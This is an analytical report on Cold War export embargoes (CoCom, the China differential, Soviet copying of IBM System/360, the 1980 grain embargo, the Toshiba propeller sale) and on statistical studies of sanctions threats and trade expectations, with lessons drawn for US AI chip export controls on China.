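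Unlike oil, which can be burned only once, a chip works for years. Suppose a country owns 1 million AI chips, loses 200,000 a year to age and can buy no more. After three years it still has 400,000. If its rival starts with 5 million and doubles its stock every year, the rival then has 40 million, and its lead has grown from 5 times as many chips to 100 times as many. The embargoed country has fallen far behind, but its remaining computers still run. Its leaders could share Nagano's worry that the opponent was growing stronger, but they would have no date like the one Suzuki gave for the oil running out. Rented computing is more like oil in this respect, because the supplier can cut it off at once.

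China can also make chips, though its best are weaker than Nvidia's, so its leaders can invest in factories and expect some return even if American sales never resume. Japan could not make enough synthetic fuel in the time its planners thought they had. It was therefore close to the rival in the three-option example that has no substitute and uses force when a cut-off is nearly certain.

China would also gain much less by seizing Taiwan's chip plants than Japan expected to gain by seizing the southern oilfields. Japanese planners expected oil production there to rise from 0.85 million tons in the first year of war to 5.3 million in the third. Copeland himself notes that the chip plants might not survive an attack, so a Chinese leader could not count on an invasion to restore supply. The remaining motive would be to deny the plants to the United States, or to fight before the gap in military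 power grew wider.

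## The Cold War embargoes on the Soviet bloc and China

The Western embargo on communist states lasted more than forty years, and neither the Soviet Union nor China went to war over it, whereas Japan went to war little more than four months after the American oil embargo began. Soviet and Chinese planners had time to learn which Western goods they could buy, which they could steal and which they would have to make themselves.

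Accounts of the period often conflate the claim that the embargo slowed the target by depriving it of goods with the claim that expecting the embargo changed the target's plans. Western agencies repeatedly tried to measure how much the embargo slowed the target. Evidence about the target's plans has to come mostly from Soviet and Chinese records, many of which are still closed.

### How CoCom worked

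The United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949. It met in Paris and had seventeen members by the end, including Japan and most of NATO. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, Texas National Security Review, 2025), CoCom never had a treaty and rested on a gentlemen's agreement, because several governments did not want to advertise that they discriminated against the Soviet bloc.

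Members kept separate lists for arms, for nuclear items and for dual-use goods, such as computers and machine tools, which have both civilian and military uses. They made decisions by consensus, and each government enforced them on its own exporters. A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception by arguing that the item had lost its military importance or that the buyer was unlikely to use it for military purposes. As relations with Moscow improved in the 1970s, there were thousands of exceptions a year. The Nixon administration allowed an American firm to sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviet Union improve its missile guidance.

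The United States also controlled goods that CoCom did not. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, a history thesis on Soviet computing, counts 1,300 categories of goods that were only on the American list in 1968. Eastern Europe could readily buy 1,100 of them from America's allies. A Soviet buyer therefore had to guess whether any Western firm would sell, whether that firm's government would ask for an exception, and whether Washington would object. The answers depended on political relations, so expected access could change a good deal between revisions of the lists.

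CoCom's members disbanded it in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which followed in 1996, has a common control list but lets each member decide what to sell and to whom.

### The stricter embargo on China

American officials at first planned a mild policy towards communist China. In 1949 a National Security Council paper, NSC 41, proposed controlling only goods essential to security. It aimed to keep China from becoming an "adjunct of Soviet power" and argued that trade with Japan and the West would help, because Beijing would come to resent its dependence on Moscow. It warned that severe restrictions would push China towards the Soviet Union and leave Washington with little to negotiate over.

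Gray describes in *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* how the Korean War overturned this approach. Washington imposed a complete embargo on China in December 1950. In January 1952 CoCom's members made their controls on China stricter than those on the Soviet Union, a gap that became known as the China differential. A China Committee, ChinCom, took over the stricter lists that September, and Japan also agreed, under heavy American pressure, to follow Washington's embargo.

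China's trade shifted toward the communist bloc, as NSC 41 had warned. The US Central Intelligence Agency calculated that the non-communist share fell from 71 percent in 1950 to 26 percent in 1954. According to Chinese figures, the Soviet share was 54.8 percent in 1952. Moscow supported 166 industrial enterprises during China's first five-year plan, but refused to help with others, including a steel plant in Wuhan, and delayed orders of military equipment. In October 1956 Premier Zhou Enlai told a government meeting that China would go on seeking Soviet aid but had to "get rid of the illusion of relying" on it.

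Zhou's remark is rare direct evidence of a Chinese leader's expectations about supply, and it shows that he doubted Moscow as a supplier. The Western allies gave up the China differential in 1957. In July 1960 the Soviet Union withdrew all its advisers and technicians, and by 1970 it accounted for about 1 percent of China's trade.

Zhang argues in *Economic Cold War* that the embargo drove Beijing to ask for far more aid than Moscow thought feasible, and that the resulting disputes contributed to the collapse of the Sino-Soviet alliance. If he is right, the embargo made China depend on a supplier that could not meet its demands, and so helped to cause the split that NSC 41 was meant to encourage through trade. The two governments also quarrelled over doctrine and over how to deal with Washington, so the embargo was at most one cause.

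Zhang also believes that the sanctions partly prompted the Great Leap Forward, the disastrous campaign of rapid industrialisation that began in 1958. This is open to doubt, because America's allies had loosened their controls the year before. Either Chinese leaders expected Western hostility to last despite this, or Mao Zedong's domestic aims mattered more than the sanctions.

President Richard Nixon ended the American embargo on China in 1971 as part of his opening to Beijing. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States let China buy technology about twice as advanced as it allowed Moscow to buy. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Washington stopped arms transfers to China and suspended export licences for dual-use goods such as satellites. Chinese officials who lived through these years had seen Washington lift restrictions to gain a partner against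 a common rival, then reimpose some over China's treatment of its own citizens.

### Why Moscow copied IBM

In the 1960s the Soviet Union had good computer designers, but its factories made few machines, and most models could not run one another's programs. Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Academy of Sciences, warned that the country was behind the United States by a factor of 22 in the number of computers it produced and 65 in their power. IBM, the leading American manufacturer, had introduced System/360, a family of small and large machines that could all run the same software. On 30 December 1967 the Soviet government issued a decree to expand the industry, and by the end of 1969 it had decided to copy System/360. The copies, known as the Ryad ("row") series, became the standard general-purpose computers of the Soviet bloc.

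Cappiello argues that the Soviet leadership gave up on its own designers because it expected to be able to buy technology abroad, and that this made Soviet progress dependent on its adversaries. Western governments were relaxing their controls on Eastern Europe, and by 1967 IBM had sold computers from its older 1400 series to Bulgaria, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Premier Alexei Kosygin told the Communist Party congress in 1966 that buying foreign patent rights would save hundreds of millions of roubles on research during the next five-year plan. Moscow also hoped that its East European partners could buy technology that CoCom kept from Soviet industry.

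The text of the decree, which researchers could read only from 2025, complicates this story. Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2025) found in *The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR* that ministers mostly ordered an expansion at home. They planned to build 4,291 computers in three years and set output targets for computing equipment totalling about 1.75 billion roubles. They also set aside 3 to 4 million roubles in hard currency for foreign samples of chipmaking equipment, and ordered talks on licences for devices such as data storage and printers.

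The retreat came later. By June 1969 a Party official was reporting that funding had fallen to little more than a third of what the government had promised. Bodrova and colleagues agree that copying IBM led to the decline of Soviet designs, but they reject the common claim that the decree ordered the copying. The working papers behind the decree remain closed, so nobody can yet check what the ministers expected of Western suppliers.

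V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project, gives a more practical explanation in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. IBM had published so much about System/360 that Soviet bookshops sold translated manuals. Officials had first hoped to work with France, and until the end of 1969 they explored licences from the British firm ICL and the German firm Siemens. The talks failed because the government did not provide enough foreign currency in time and political conflicts made ties with the West unstable.

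This points to a different expectation from the one in Cappiello's account. Officials who trusted Western supply would have had good reason to sign with ICL or Siemens and get the makers' help. Soviet officials instead chose IBM's design, which their engineers could reproduce without any supplier's consent, as a buyer who doubted its access might do. Hopes of access probably made foreign designs attractive, and doubts about access then favoured IBM's. Expectations of access were not the only cause. *How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025) emphasises rivalry between Soviet ministries and the leadership's failure to see how important computers would become.

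Copying IBM removed many of the risks of developing a new series, according to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980). But Soviet designers then had to stay compatible with IBM, and analysts expected them to fall further behind. They put the bloc about seven years behind the West in the mid-1970s and predicted that in the late 1980s it would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* found the project at least three years late. Soviet factories made 5,800 computers between 1966 and 1970, while IBM was installing more than 1,200 System/360s every month in 1967.

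The case gives some support to the argument for selling a rival slightly outdated products to weaken its own industry. But the precedent is weak, because Soviet computing was already far behind when Moscow decided to copy, and a purely domestic programme might have done no better.

### The trade opening of 1972 and its collapse

Copeland, whose theory holds that leaders act on the trade they expect, uses the 1970s as a test because the superpowers traded so little. An Independent Institute review of his 2024 book summarises the argument. A trade deal Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger reached in 1972 raised Soviet hopes. Moscow then pulled back for a while in Vietnam and let Washington take control of the diplomacy over the 1973 war between Israel and Egypt. When scandal at home kept the Americans from delivering on the deal, Moscow renewed its support in Vietnam, moved into several African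 countries and invaded Afghanistan.

Congress did much of the damage with the Jackson-Vanik amendment of December 1974, which made normal trade terms for communist countries depend on free emigration, chiefly with Soviet Jews in mind. Emigration had not been among the terms of the 1972 trade agreement, which Moscow then refused to bring into force. This resembles the problem that Pauly found with senders who have several grievances against one target.

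Records in Russian archives support part of Copeland's case. Yungblyud (2024), in *Trade and Scientific-Technical Cooperation with the USSR on the U.S. Leadership’s Agenda*, found that Moscow based its policy on the idea that trade and scientific exchange could give peace a material foundation, while Washington was more pragmatic. He describes the collapse of these ties in three stages: the 1974 amendment, the Carter administration's threats of sanctions over human rights from 1977, and the dismantling of scientific cooperation between the end of 1979 and late 1982.

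It is harder to show that disappointment over trade caused Soviet aggression. In October 1973, when hopes for trade should have been high, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev threatened to send troops to Egypt without the Americans, and Washington put its forces on alert. Portugal's withdrawal from Angola in 1975 gave Moscow an opening there unrelated to tariffs. The invasion of Afghanistan came five years after the amendment, and its immediate purpose was to save a failing communist government on the Soviet border.

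A more modest reading is that the collapse left Moscow with less to lose. By 1979 the Soviet Union had little reason to expect American technology on good terms in return for restraint, so threatening to withhold that technology could hardly deter it. Grain was the large American supply that remained.

### The grain embargo of 1980

On 4 January 1980, days after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter stopped grain sales to the Soviet Union beyond the 8 million tons a year covered by an existing five-year agreement. Soviet farmers had just had a disastrous harvest. According to the CIA's *USSR* (1981), which assesses how Moscow adjusted to the embargo, the order denied the country 17 million tons of American wheat and maize in the year to September 1980.

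The other main exporters would not cut their sales, but all except Argentina promised not to replace the American grain. They agreed to keep their sales at "traditional" levels, which in practice meant at least as much as they had ever sold. The CIA's figures, in millions of tons, show how Moscow rearranged its purchases.

| Supplier | Expected before the embargo, 1979/80 | Estimated imports, 1979/80 | Forecast, 1980/81 |
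|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.9 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| Argentina | 3.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Canada | 2.4 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Australia | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Others | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| Total | 36.0 | 27.6 | 34.1 |

Moscow replaced about half of what it had lost in the first year and drew down its stocks to feed its livestock. Meat production fell by 3 percent in 1980, although the CIA had expected no change. Buying from many countries also required smaller ships and congested Soviet ports, which probably limited imports even where grain was available.

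The Christian Science Monitor's *The grain embargo did pinch the Russians* argues that such figures understate the effect. The harvest was worse than Western forecasters had assumed, so without the embargo Moscow would have bought still more grain. Between 1978 and 1980 the average slaughter weight fell by 5 percent for cattle and 8 percent for pigs, though the poor harvest caused some of that loss.

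Soviet buyers also changed how they planned. The CIA expected them to contract for more grain than their ports could handle, in case some exporters delivered late. In 1980 they signed an agreement with Argentina for 22.5 million tons of maize, sorghum and soybeans between 1981 and 1985 (*Grain deal helps Soviets edge out US as Argentina's top trade partner*, The Christian Science Monitor). A buyer that distrusted its main supplier would do both, but Argentine sales had been growing since the mid-1970s, and two bad harvests in a row would have made Moscow look for grain everywhere anyway.

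The CIA also doubted that the change would outlast the embargo. It predicted that if the embargo ended, Moscow would buy more American maize and soybeans and cancel or postpone similar orders elsewhere, because American grain travelled in larger ships and cost less to transport. Later evidence is inconclusive. President Ronald Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981, and by 1983/84 the American share of world exports of wheat, maize and soybeans was lower than before the embargo, according to farmdoc daily (2018). But the US Department of Agriculture concluded in 1986 that the stronger dollar explained most of the fall in American exports.

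Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989. Carter had kept delivering the 8 million tons of grain covered by a written agreement, so Soviet buyers had reason to conclude that grain under such an agreement was fairly safe and that any further sales depended on politics.

### The pipeline and the propellers

In December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law, and Reagan imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union, partly targeting equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the sanctions to European companies that used American technology, much as the foreign direct product rule now reaches chip factories abroad.

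European governments were furious. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said "We have been deeply wounded by a friend," and several governments told their firms to ignore Washington and fulfil their contracts. Moscow kept its European suppliers and went on building the pipeline. Reagan dropped the sanctions that November. Lind and Mastanduno cite an assessment that the sanctions left the Soviet Union "virtually unaffected".

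Soviet officials had little need to revise their plans, since they could reasonably have expected Western European governments to keep resisting American demands over trade with the East, as they had for years. Western Europe wanted Soviet gas and Soviet orders. Under a joint embargo, the target's expected access depends largely on the least committed supplier able to provide the goods.

Moscow also obtained a great deal of Western technology covertly. In 1963 the KGB, the Soviet security service, set up Directorate T for this purpose, and by the early 1980s about a thousand of its agents worldwide were working on it. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands, some of it from open sources. The permanent directorate is among the better signs that Soviet leaders expected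 the controls to last, although they would have spied on Western weapons makers in any case.

The best-known evasion involved a willing seller. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union eight computer-controlled milling machines, and the Norwegian state firm Kongsberg supplied the control units. The export application described a simpler machine. A Leningrad shipyard used the equipment to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines much harder for NATO to track. The US government learned of the sale from an informant at the end of 1986.

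Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling Moscow similar equipment in breach of the rules. Embargoes therefore depend on what sellers expect as well as what the target expects. A firm that believes its competitors will cheat has less reason to refuse an order, and each sale makes that belief more accurate.

### How much the controls slowed the Soviet Union

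Nobody has a reliable figure for how much the embargo delayed Soviet military technology. The economist Philip Hanson, who wrote an authoritative study of Soviet purchases of Western technology, concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped to delay progress. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's work on export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. In 1982 the CIA found that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits.

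The Defense Department later used documents from a Soviet defector to calculate that Soviet collection had shortened the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. That is hard to reconcile with Mountain's estimate, because a steady decline would have left the lead at about nine years in 1978, roughly double his upper figure or more. Officials who wanted stricter enforcement also had a reason to describe the lead as shrinking.

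A lead is also different from the effect of the controls. If Soviet electronics would have been five years behind with free trade and were in fact seven years behind, the embargo accounts for two of those years. Estimating the five years requires judging how well Soviet industry would have used what it bought, and the evidence on that is discouraging. Factory managers earned rewards by meeting production quotas, and new technology disrupted production. In one chemical plant, Soviet managers made the British suppliers replace the instruction "open valve A" with directions to use both hands and turn it three times anticlockwise. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet economic system held the country back more than CoCom did.

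CoCom still arguably worked well enough. It existed to keep the West ahead, and the West stayed ahead for four decades. A smuggled machine costs more, arrives late and comes without the maker's engineers. The Soviet bloc could study IBM's manuals freely but still had trouble with maintenance and software, which IBM routinely provided to its customers. Enforcement also varied. The system worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when members agreed on a short list of militarily important goods, so the leaks of the 1970s and 1980s may be a better argument for shorter lists than against embargoes.

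The controls probably caused some delay in military electronics, but its length is unknown. The Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival throughout. Hanson's "probably" is about as much confidence as the evidence allows, even though the Soviet economy made it easier for the embargo to work.

### Three lessons, and how far they apply to chips

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons for controls on China: lists grow, goods leak and allies quarrel.

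CoCom's lists grew because almost any industry can help an army. In 1976 the Bucy Report, an influential American study, argued for controlling the know-how to make products as well as the products. It treated even ordinary commercial computing as a concern, because such computing would raise the Soviet population's "cultural preparedness" to use advanced technology. Officials then listed fifteen broad fields of critical technology. Crises added to the pressure for tighter controls. After trucks from a factory with Western equipment carried Soviet troops into Afghanistan, members of Congress wanted to know why the sale had been allowed. In the 1980s the Defense Department still insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

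Each addition gave allies more reason to object and customers more reason to avoid American parts. Lind and Mastanduno report that the American share of the world satellite market fell from 63 to 41 percent between 1998 and 2005, after Congress had tightened the rules on satellite exports. Carter and Reagan also used trade controls to respond to events such as the trial of a dissident. Exporters called this "light switch" diplomacy and complained that they could not plan contracts around it.

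The growth of the lists is the lesson that applies most easily to chips. American chip controls have widened almost every year since 2022, and Chinese firms, like Soviet buyers, have used shell companies and third countries to evade the controls. The analogy is weaker in other respects, and most of the differences favour China.

The largest difference is in what a country does with the technology it obtains. Chinese companies compete at home and abroad and have a record of mastering foreign technology and then leading the market. China now supplies about 80 percent of the world's lithium-ion batteries. In chips, its largest manufacturer, SMIC, used older lithography machines to make processors that American officials had hoped to put beyond its reach. Yet SMIC gets far fewer usable chips from its production than TSMC does. A country can therefore absorb a technology well and still have too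 few chips for AI, so the controls have more room to slow China than the comparison with batteries implies.

Warsaw Pact countries never accounted for more than 10 percent of the trade of CoCom's members. China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding minerals that their factories need. An ally that joins an embargo on China today therefore gives up more trade and risks more serious retaliation than CoCom's members did.

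The allies were not fully united even when Soviet armies stood in the middle of Europe, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, faces no comparable threat from China. Some American specialists, including Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein, have proposed a new multilateral body that they call "CoCom's daughter", citing the allies' close coordination of controls on Russia after it invaded Ukraine. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it because they think a formal body would force governments to choose between Washington and their largest market, and that some, such as South Korea, might refuse to join.

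CoCom's decisions applied to all its members at once. With no equivalent body today, the United States negotiates with each ally separately, and it announced its chip controls before its partners had adopted theirs. Chinese firms could anticipate the allies' controls, and they used the interval to stockpile chips, chemicals and lithography machines that the allies were still free to sell.

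## Statistical studies of sanctions threats and trade expectations

The American oil embargo on Japan and the grain embargo on the Soviet Union are well known because Washington cut off supply. Successful threats are harder to find, because the target gives in, trade continues and neither government has much reason to publicise the episode. Researchers who count only the embargoes that took place will therefore find mostly failed threats, a problem known as a selection effect. This matters for chips because a target that gives in to a threat is responding to a loss of supply that it expects but hasn't yet suffered.

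### Threats that worked before any sanctions

For years most statistical work used a list of sanctions cases compiled by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. They judged 34 percent of the sanctions between 1900 and 1990 successful. Robert Pape reviewed the same cases more strictly and accepted only 5 percent. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, noted that only 5 of the 116 cases ended at the threat stage. The compilers had rated four of those five as complete successes.

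Sanctions cost both sides money, so a target that believes the threat and would rather concede than face them should concede at once. A sender that would rather back down than impose them should never make the threat. If both governments knew each other's preferences and could divide whatever was in dispute, every threat would succeed. On this view, governments impose sanctions because they misjudge each other's resolve, can't commit to keeping a bargain, or disagree over something they can't divide. The models that Drezner reviewed differ over which of these reasons matters, but all predict that most successes come before sanctions begin.

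To test this, Drezner needed documented threats. American law requires officials to make threats openly in many disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and the environment, and other scholars had already listed these cases. He combined 195 of the cases and counted a success only when the target carried out what it had promised.

| Dispute | Ended at the threat | Success rate | Went on to sanctions | Success rate |
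|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 71 | 56% | 15 | 33% |
| Labour standards | 26 | 58% | 7 | 0% |
| Environment | 38 | 92% | 38 | 53% |
| All | 135 | 67% | 60 | 42% |

The overall difference is highly significant, although the difference for trade barriers alone just misses the usual thresholds. The 67 percent can mislead because it leaves out the 60 threats that failed and led to sanctions. If they are included, threats alone succeeded in 90 of 195 disputes, or 46 percent, which is barely better than the rate for sanctions. Drezner's data still support his main point, because 90 of the 115 successes came before any trade stopped, and a study of imposed sanctions would have missed those 90.

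Most of these disputes had lower stakes than a war or an arms race. Drezner replies that high stakes should make threats and sanctions alike less successful, so the pattern should hold. He also gives examples from security policy, including a 1990 case in which the United States tied a trade agreement to Mikhail Gorbachev's promise not to use force in Lithuania. Drezner counts this as a success, and it is close to the bargain that a conditional chip policy would offer Beijing over Taiwan. But the restraint did not last long, and Soviet troops killed civilians in the Lithuanian capital in January 1991.

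### Why adversaries concede little

Drezner's earlier paper, *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998), studied another kind of expectation, namely how often the two governments expect to quarrel in future. Drezner argued that a government that expects many more disputes is more willing to impose sanctions, even expensive ones, but less willing to give in to them, because the sender could exploit the concession later.

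Suppose a target would lose 10 units from sanctions and 6 from conceding. It would concede to a friendly state. But it may expect that conceding to an adversary would also weaken it in later disputes, adding a loss of 7. Conceding would then lose it 13 in total, so it accepts the sanctions.

In *The Sanctions Paradox*, Drezner (1999) predicts that a country will threaten an ally with sanctions only when the ally would lose far more than it would, and that it will then win significant concessions. He expects threats between adversaries to be frequent but to win only moderate concessions when the target has much more to lose, and minor ones otherwise. Drezner opens the book with two cases that fit these predictions. Sanctions cost Iraq about half its national product after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, but it did not withdraw. The United States denied Israel only $10 billion in loan guarantees,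 and a new Israeli government agreed in 1992 to freeze new settlements.

*The Sanctions Paradox* reports strong statistical support for its model. It measures expected conflict by alignment, meaning whether the two states are allies or adversaries. This measure is reasonable but indirect. Senders also tend to ask adversaries for more, so adversaries' small concessions could reflect larger demands as well as fear of future disputes.

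The United States and China expect further conflict, so the model predicts frequent American restrictions and, at best, moderate Chinese concessions. It predicts this even if Beijing fully believes the threat and trusts Washington to restore supply. Under this model, solving the assurance dilemma would therefore not be enough to win large concessions.

### Larger samples and weaker results

To test threats more widely, Morgan, Bapat and Krustev built a new list of 888 cases in which a government threatened or imposed sanctions, published in *The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, 1971–2000*. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014) extended it to 1,412 cases in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* by searching newspapers and news digests. Governments imposed sanctions in 60 percent of the 1,412 cases.

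The success rate depends heavily on the definition of success. If only full or partial surrender by the target counts, 27 percent of all cases succeeded, or 37.5 percent of those with a known outcome. If negotiated settlements count too, the figures are 41 and 56 percent. Under the broader definition there were 576 successes, of which 262, or 45 percent, came at the threat stage. Threat-stage successes are common in this larger sample, but they do not dominate as they do in Drezner's.

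In *Talking to the Hand*, Morgan and Kobayashi (2021) then used these data to test the bargaining explanation. Of the 625 threats with enough information, 134 (21 percent) succeeded. Senders imposed sanctions after 285 of the 491 failures, and 93 of those sanctions (33 percent) worked. Drezner's method, which leaves out threats that led to sanctions, would put the success rate of threats at 39 percent (134 of 340). By that method, the apparent advantage of threats over sanctions is about 7 percentage points here, compared with 25 in Drezner's sample.

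They mainly wanted to know whether governments act on what they expect of each other. The model they tested predicts that a target will give in more readily when the issue matters a great deal to the sender, because the sender is then more likely to carry out its threat. They treated military actions, territorial disputes and arms supplies as the issues that matter most to senders, but found that targets gave in less often on these issues. Their estimates imply that threats with low costs for the sender succeeded about 11 percent of the time on these issues, compared with about 23 percent on others.

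The model also predicts that senders will hesitate to impose very costly sanctions on a target that has defied the threat of them, because such a target is probably determined. In fact, senders imposed sanctions more often when the expected cost to the target was high, in about 66 percent of cases compared with 55 percent otherwise. Only the prediction that threats work better when carrying them out would cost the sender little held up, and even this result lost significance once Morgan and Kobayashi allowed for other influences. They conclude that senders and targets pay little attention to each other, at least in the way the theory requires, and suggest studying sanctions as law enforcement to which firms adjust.

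Morgan and Kobayashi's measures are crude. Coders judged the expected costs from press reports and histories, and a yes-or-no variable recorded how much a government cared about an issue. But the results changed little when they excluded trade disputes, used the looser definition of success or corrected for selection. The study weakens the claim that careful mutual forecasting produces the selection effect, but it does not disprove the effect itself, which they accept. It also gives a discouraging figure for threats over security issues, which include Taiwan.

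They also found that threats succeeded much more often when the sender stated clearly what the target had to change, which American chip rules have rarely done. Having something left to withhold may also help. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a study of American foreign aid, argues that donors can change a recipient's behaviour by threatening to cut aid as well as by cutting it.

*Economic coercion and the problem of sanctions-proofing* (Cilizoglu and Bapat, 2020) examines target governments that prepare for sanctions by borrowing abroad. Some get interest-free money from friendly states, while others face interest rates so high that they have to give in. Domestic chips would give China similar protection, and a government that wants to discourage further restrictions has a reason to exaggerate how well protected it is.

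### The weapons programmes that never began

Even a list of threats omits countries that may have complied because they expected sanctions otherwise. American law, for example, threatens sanctions against any country that tests a nuclear device. Morgan and colleagues list a country only when it violates such a law, because counting every compliant country as a success would vastly exaggerate the power of threats.

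*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) examines how the threat of sanctions affected which states started nuclear weapons programmes. In the late 1970s Congress made the threat credible by writing it into law, and the United States began to punish offenders regularly. Miller argues that, after that, states dependent on the United States economically or for their security no longer started programmes. Only insulated, inward-looking governments did, and sanctions seldom stopped them.

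Suppose, for example, that ten states would start programmes if they expected no penalty, and eight of them depend on American trade or protection. Once the sanctions law passes, those eight hold back. The other two go ahead and continue despite being sanctioned. Sanctions then appear to have failed in both cases where they were imposed, although the threat of them prevented eight programmes.

According to a Brown University profile of Nicholas Miller, nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterwards. Miller used a worldwide sample covering 1950 to 2000, a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that the more a state depended on the United States, the more likely it was not to start one.

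In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), Miller concludes from the cases of Pakistan and Taiwan that a credible threat of sanctions can stop a nuclear programme already under way if the state is dependent and had underestimated the risk. This is what one would expect if beliefs about sanctions affect a state's choices. The threat gives such a government new information, so it may reconsider, whereas a government that foresaw the penalty and started anyway has already decided that it can bear it.

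Reviewers in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum on international security, largely accepted the argument when Miller developed it in a later book. One of them, Julia MacDonald, called his account of American sanctions convincing. Part of the decline has other explanations, though. During the 1970s the main nuclear exporters began coordinating their controls and more states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made a nuclear programme harder to supply and to justify. Miller himself thinks that dependent states were also more sensitive to the norms Washington promoted, so dependence may measure agreement with those norms as well as fear of sanctions.

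Of the statistical studies of sanctions, Miller's comes closest to technology denial, because the sanctions it examines were meant to keep a strategic technology from spreading and worked through what governments expected to lose. But the threat was conditional, unlike the chip controls, so South Korea could keep American trade and protection by giving up one programme. China also does not rely on the United States for its defence, and losing access to chips is a much smaller loss than losing an ally.

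Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that nuclear power makes a country more able to build a bomb, but argues that a country with reactors is more likely to be caught running a secret programme and would be hurt more by sanctions. The same logic bears on whether Washington should sell chips to China at all, since sales would give China something to lose. The risk of military use is greater with chips, however, because a data centre can switch from commercial to military work without new equipment, whereas a power reactor needs further plants before it can contribute to a bomb.

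Miller (2019) advises policymakers to give states that comply prompt and meaningful relief and to put nuclear aims ahead of other disputes, which fits Pauly's advice to keep separate demands apart.

### Reading expectations from imports

The sanctions studies use proxies for expectations, such as a recorded threat, an alliance or a law. Economists who study tariffs have come closer to measuring expectations by inferring them from what firms do.

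The idea depends on an investment that pays off only later. Suppose a Chinese manufacturer must spend 25 to enter the American market, where it would earn 5 a year while high tariffs last and 15 a year once they end. If it expects the tariffs to stay, it expects to earn 15 over three years and does not enter. If it expects them to end after the first year, it expects to earn 35 and enters. Today's tariff is the same in both cases, so researchers can infer something about firms' expectations from how many invest.

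Alessandria, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Trade war and peace*, applied this to the tariffs that President Trump imposed on China from 2018. They followed American imports in thousands of narrow product categories from July 2014 to June 2024, and compared them with European imports and with goods from other countries. Some products faced much larger tariff increases than others, which let them separate their effect from general trends.

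Before 2018, imports of the products that would later face the largest tariff increases did not fall relative to other imports. Alessandria and colleagues infer that firms did not expect the trade war, although Trump had promised tariffs in his campaign. In the first two years, each percentage point of extra tariff reduced imports by roughly 2.5 percent. The decline paused, then resumed, and reached more than 4 percent per point by 2024.

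The later decline could mean that firms were adjusting slowly or had stopped expecting the tariffs to end. To separate the two, Alessandria and colleagues built a model of exporters who pay to enter a market and gradually become better at selling there. They used Chinese company data to set the model's speed of adjustment, then found the beliefs about future tariffs that would reproduce the actual imports.

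| Year (July to June) | Chance, as firms saw it, that the tariffs would end within a year | Average future tariff that firms expected |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 74.5% | 7.2% |
| 2020 | 71.6% | 7.3% |
| 2021 | 34.8% | 9.8% |
| 2022 | 29.7% | 10.4% |
| 2023 | 20.8% | 11.9% |

The expected tariff is an average over all future years that gives less weight to distant ones. It was 12.7 percent in 2018, because firms saw a 13.6 percent chance each year that China would lose its normal trade status and face the very high tariff rates set in 1930. The trade war made that outcome less likely, so expected tariffs fell under President Trump while actual tariffs rose sharply. Under President Biden, actual tariffs barely moved, but firms came to believe they would last, and the expected rate rose by 4.6 percentage points.

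Expectations had large effects in the model. If the tariffs stay for good but firms always see a 21 percent chance of their ending within a year, American imports from China settle about 39 percent below their earlier level, compared with about 53 percent if firms think the same tariffs are permanent. The size of this difference depends on the model's assumptions. The model's speed of adjustment is based on company data from 2004 to 2007. If firms took longer to move their supply chains during the pandemic, some of that delay would appear in the model as growing pessimism.

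In 1980 the United States gave China low tariffs that the president had to renew every year. Trade grew slowly at first, then faster as renewal came to seem safe. Alessandria and colleagues attribute this pattern partly to doubts about whether the policy would last. Chinese buyers of the H200 face similar doubts, so a licence that an agency could withdraw next year may restore sales without persuading them to plan on continued access.

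### Could the method work for chips?

The tariff study's method could not be transferred directly to chip controls, because it needs thousands of products with different exposure to the policy and the chip rules cover only a handful. A tariff also lets trade continue at a higher price, whereas a ban cuts recorded trade to almost nothing, leaving little data from which to infer expectations. Much of China's access to advanced chips comes through rented computing and smuggling, which customs statistics do not record as Chinese imports.

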